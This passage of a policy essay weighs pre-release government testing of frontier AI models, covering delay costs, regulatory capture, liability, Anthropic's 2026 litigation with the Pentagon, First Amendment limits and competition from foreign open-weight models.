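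Whether a delay is worth it depends on how likely a disaster is and how well the tests work. Suppose a new model would add $40 billion a year to the economy compared with its predecessor. Holding it back for 30 days costs about $3.3 billion, and for 90 days about $9.9 billion. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the 30-day delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about a third of a percentage point, and the 90-day delay if it cuts the risk by about one percentage point. Neither delay is worth it if the risk is one in 10,000, but both are if the risk is 5% and the tests would prevent at least a fifth of disasters.

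Most new models are modest upgrades, so a 90-day review of every one would be hard to justify. A short check for new dangerous abilities, followed by a longer review only if it finds any, would avoid most of the delay and expense. Staged release also helps, because some of the people who would benefit most can use the model during the review. Even the essay against an FDA for AI accepts that cybersecurity defenders should get powerful tools early.

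Developers already delay their own work. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and postponed training its next model by six weeks. A delay of a few weeks therefore need not ruin a company. A company that delays voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a mandatory review would at least apply to its American competitors too.

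The tests would be fairly cheap. If Congress gave CAISI the $100 million a year that Sexton recommends and it examined 20 models, the government would spend $5 million on each, while a developer may spend hundreds of millions training one. Companies would also have to pay their own testers and lawyers. The delay would probably cost more than the tests, unlike in drug regulation, where the required experiments make up most of the cost.

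### Do the rules protect the big companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. In an explanation quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a big developer can absorb, especially if it sells a single family of models. He says they don't work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting.

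Fixed compliance costs favour large developers. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion and 4% for one that takes in $500 million. A start-up that takes in $10 million can't comply.

But most of the serious proposals would exempt start-ups. Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to hire a licensed evaluator only once their revenue reaches $5 billion. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, is more open to Sacks's criticism because its threshold is based only on computing power, but few small companies can afford to train a model with the required 10²⁶ operations.

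But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download, customise and run with few protections. An exemption threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would leave some of those models untested. To address this, the government could test a small developer's model at public expense if there is good reason to think it is dangerous. The developer would still have to wait, but it wouldn't need a compliance department.

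Daniel Carpenter's research gives some support to each side. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), he and David Moss argue that people diagnose capture too readily. They say a critic should show that a policy shifted away from the public interest and that the industry's efforts caused the shift. Amodei's support for a law is not enough to show this, particularly since the law would restrict his own company.

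An earlier article by Carpenter, *Protection without Capture* (2004), gives Sacks more support. It uses a mathematical model to show that drug approval can favour established producers even when nobody has captured the regulator. For instance, patients press hardest for the first treatment for their disease, so the first drug is approved faster than later ones that may be just as good. An honest AI regulator could similarly favour OpenAI and Anthropic because its staff already know how their models work.

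Carpenter also suspects that approval works best in an industry with a few large firms, which can afford to produce the reports a regulator wants. A regulator that finds it convenient to supervise three big developers has little reason to welcome a fourth. Congress could counter this by requiring the regulator to publish how long it takes to review models from new developers and from established ones.

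Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm a product has caused (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability doesn't delay a model's release, and it gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. The European Union's strict new liability rules start on December 9, 2026.

Liability works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It therefore has too little reason to be careful. Victims may also struggle to prove which model helped an attacker. Congress doesn't have to choose between liability and pre-release approval, and Carpenter notes that the two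 exist side by side in many industries.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The libertarian Cato Institute fears that an FDA for AI "would likely punish politically disfavored companies". It considers the danger especially high for AI because people use it to produce speech. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows the worry is reasonable, although it did not involve a safety test.

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, among other uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts of what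 followed.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a three-day deadline. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military.

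Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had broken the procurement law it relied on. The government's entire justification for its three actions was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of them. Officials conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had continued to negotiate a contract with the company after declaring it a threat. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

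Less than a month later, Anthropic lost a second case, over a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2–1 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. The law covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working for the government. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic couldn't switch off Claude remotely, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon couldn't use old versions forever. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought "manipulate" meant something deceptive, such as sabotage, and did not cover a company that openly enforced its contract terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same label.

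The two rulings can both stand, because they concern different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin thought the Pentagon had acted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court thought it was reacting to a rejected contract term.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

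A hostile regulator could do more harm with the power to block releases than with either designation. The Pentagon could cut Anthropic off from the government and its contractors, but a regulator with a veto could keep a model from every customer in the country.

But the government already has several ways to hurt a developer, and rejecting a testing law would not remove them. In June it used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. The Cato Institute, which opposes drug-style approval, considers the current improvised system worse in some ways than a formal licensing process. Under a licensing law, officials would have to publish their reasons, companies could appeal and Congress would set limits. So the risk of abuse is a better argument for writing the law carefully than for having no law.

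### Making the power harder to abuse

The Pentagon case suggests that a testing law should require officials to name the danger in terms that Congress has defined. If the law lists the dangerous abilities and the result that counts as a failure, an official who blocks a model has to show that the model got that result. The regulator can keep the test questions secret, so that developers don't train models to pass them, but should publish the pass mark. Vague wording would remove much of this protection against abuse. The September ruling depended largely on the meaning of one verb, and a power to block any model that seems unacceptably dangerous would give officials at least as much room for interpretation.

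The government should also have to give its reasons when it acts, instead of assembling them later for a lawsuit. An order could expire after two days unless the regulator had published an explanation. Any secret evidence would go to a judge.

Even some people who wanted the Pentagon to win support court review. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin's decision for giving too little weight to the military's needs, but agrees with her that the government must not be able to end judicial review just by invoking "national security". The main problem is delay, since Lin's final ruling came exactly six months after Trump's announcement, about half the useful life of many AI models. A company would need a hearing within days, and judges would need their own technical advisers, or they would probably defer to the government's experts.

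An independent board would be harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary, whom the president can fire at any time. Its members could come from both parties and serve long, staggered terms. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several such boards while they fought their removal in court, so Congress can't rely on job protection alone. Congress could also require professional evaluators to find that a model had failed a published test before the board or the Secretary could block it, so that politicians could not invent a danger.

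Regulators could ignore a real problem with a model to help a friendly company. Courts would find that kind of abuse hard to correct, because the company that benefits won't sue. Publishing the evaluators' findings on every approved model, with dangerous details removed, would at least let competitors and journalists notice the abuse.

### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment protects free speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that make people get permission before they speak. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that drug-style approval for software that generates speech sounds a lot like a prior restraint. The law on this is unsettled.

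The closest precedent dates from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and the government required him to get an arms-export licence. A federal court ruled that his code was speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that an appeals court later distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and that the case does not bind other courts. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no person can read, so Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them, but probably does protect the algorithms. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, agrees about the weights, because they mainly instruct a machine.

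*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues instead that the First Amendment protects language models, because developers build them out of speech and exercise editorial judgement when they choose the training data. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would describe the world very differently from one trained on MSNBC. The paper adds that the law protects digital images and music files even though people can't read their raw data. If courts accept this argument, the government would have to show that a law restricting models serves a compelling interest and restricts no more than it needs to. Paradis points out that national-security laws sometimes pass that test.

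Mark and Scher think approval rules would probably survive even if models count as speech, because an approval procedure can include protections for the developer. But those protections might weaken the rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to ban a film and carry the burden of proof. Drug law puts that burden on the company, which is what makes drug approval so powerful. A court that applied *Freedman* to AI models could move the burden to the regulator.

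The Court has been more lenient about permits that don't depend on what anyone says. In 2002 it upheld Chicago's permits for large events in public parks without requiring the *Freedman* protections. A law requiring tests of whether a model can break into a power grid should therefore be fairly safe, but one requiring tests of whether its answers are politically balanced would be at serious risk of being struck down. China's rule about "core socialist values" would have almost no chance in an American court. Tests for whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon fall somewhere in between, though Paradis notes that courts have long given governments more freedom to punish people who distribute instructions for crimes.

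TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals to regulate what AI produces would fail. Its examples are bans on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on expert advice from AI. These bans restrict content much more directly than a test for hacking ability does.

Congress could not avoid the problem by requiring only disclosure, either. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that forcing a company to publish information can also violate its right to free speech. California's rules are an early test case. Whatever Congress chooses, Mark and Scher think it will have to pass a new statute, because courts no longer let agencies claim such an important power under an old law that doesn't clearly grant it.

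### Models from abroad

An American law can stop a foreign developer from selling an untested model in the United States, but not from putting the weights online. The best open-weight models now come from China and are only months behind the best American ones. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects other developers to match Anthropic's Mythos models, and warns that Americans know little about what China may already have.

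If a comparable open-weight model arrives six months later, blocking a dangerous American model gives the country about six months to prepare. That could be very valuable against a model that helps with hacking, because software companies can find and repair many flaws in that time. The delay would help much less against a model that helps people design pathogens, since new vaccines and better disease surveillance usually take longer. The block would still prevent attacks that used the model during those six months.

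Some people fear that testing would use up the American lead over China. A 90-day wait before release would halve a six-month lead in the models customers can buy, but not the lead in research, because the developer could keep using the model internally and training its successor. Amodei's proposed wait also covers internal use, so it could slow American research while Chinese developers continued. Delaying a release can also slow competitors that train their own models on the outputs of American ones, because they can't do this until they have access.

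The government has other ways to limit foreign models that haven't passed the tests. It could refuse to buy them and require its contractors to do the same. It could also bar American cloud companies and app stores from offering them. The largest open-weight models need expensive specialised hardware, so most businesses rent access instead of running their own copies. A rule for cloud companies would therefore reach many of these businesses, but not a criminal group that had its own hardware or rented some in another country. These rules would also hurt American researchers and start-ups that depend on cheap open models, unless the government tested popular foreign models itself and allowed the safe ones.

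Restricting China's supply of advanced chips might keep its developers further behind. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes many of those chips, disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, and Amodei has one in keeping competitors behind.

In the long run, only an agreement between countries could apply the same tests to all the leading developers. Without one, Carpenter expects countries with cheaper requirements to attract more AI laboratories, which would pressure stricter countries to relax their rules. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis endorsed it on November 30, VandeHei and Allen report. Governments could accept that principle without agreeing on any tests. A narrower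 agreement might be more useful, such as a promise not to publish the weights of any model that gives real help with biological weapons. China and the United States both have good reason to fear such a model, whoever releases it, and China already makes companies test chatbots before opening them to the public.
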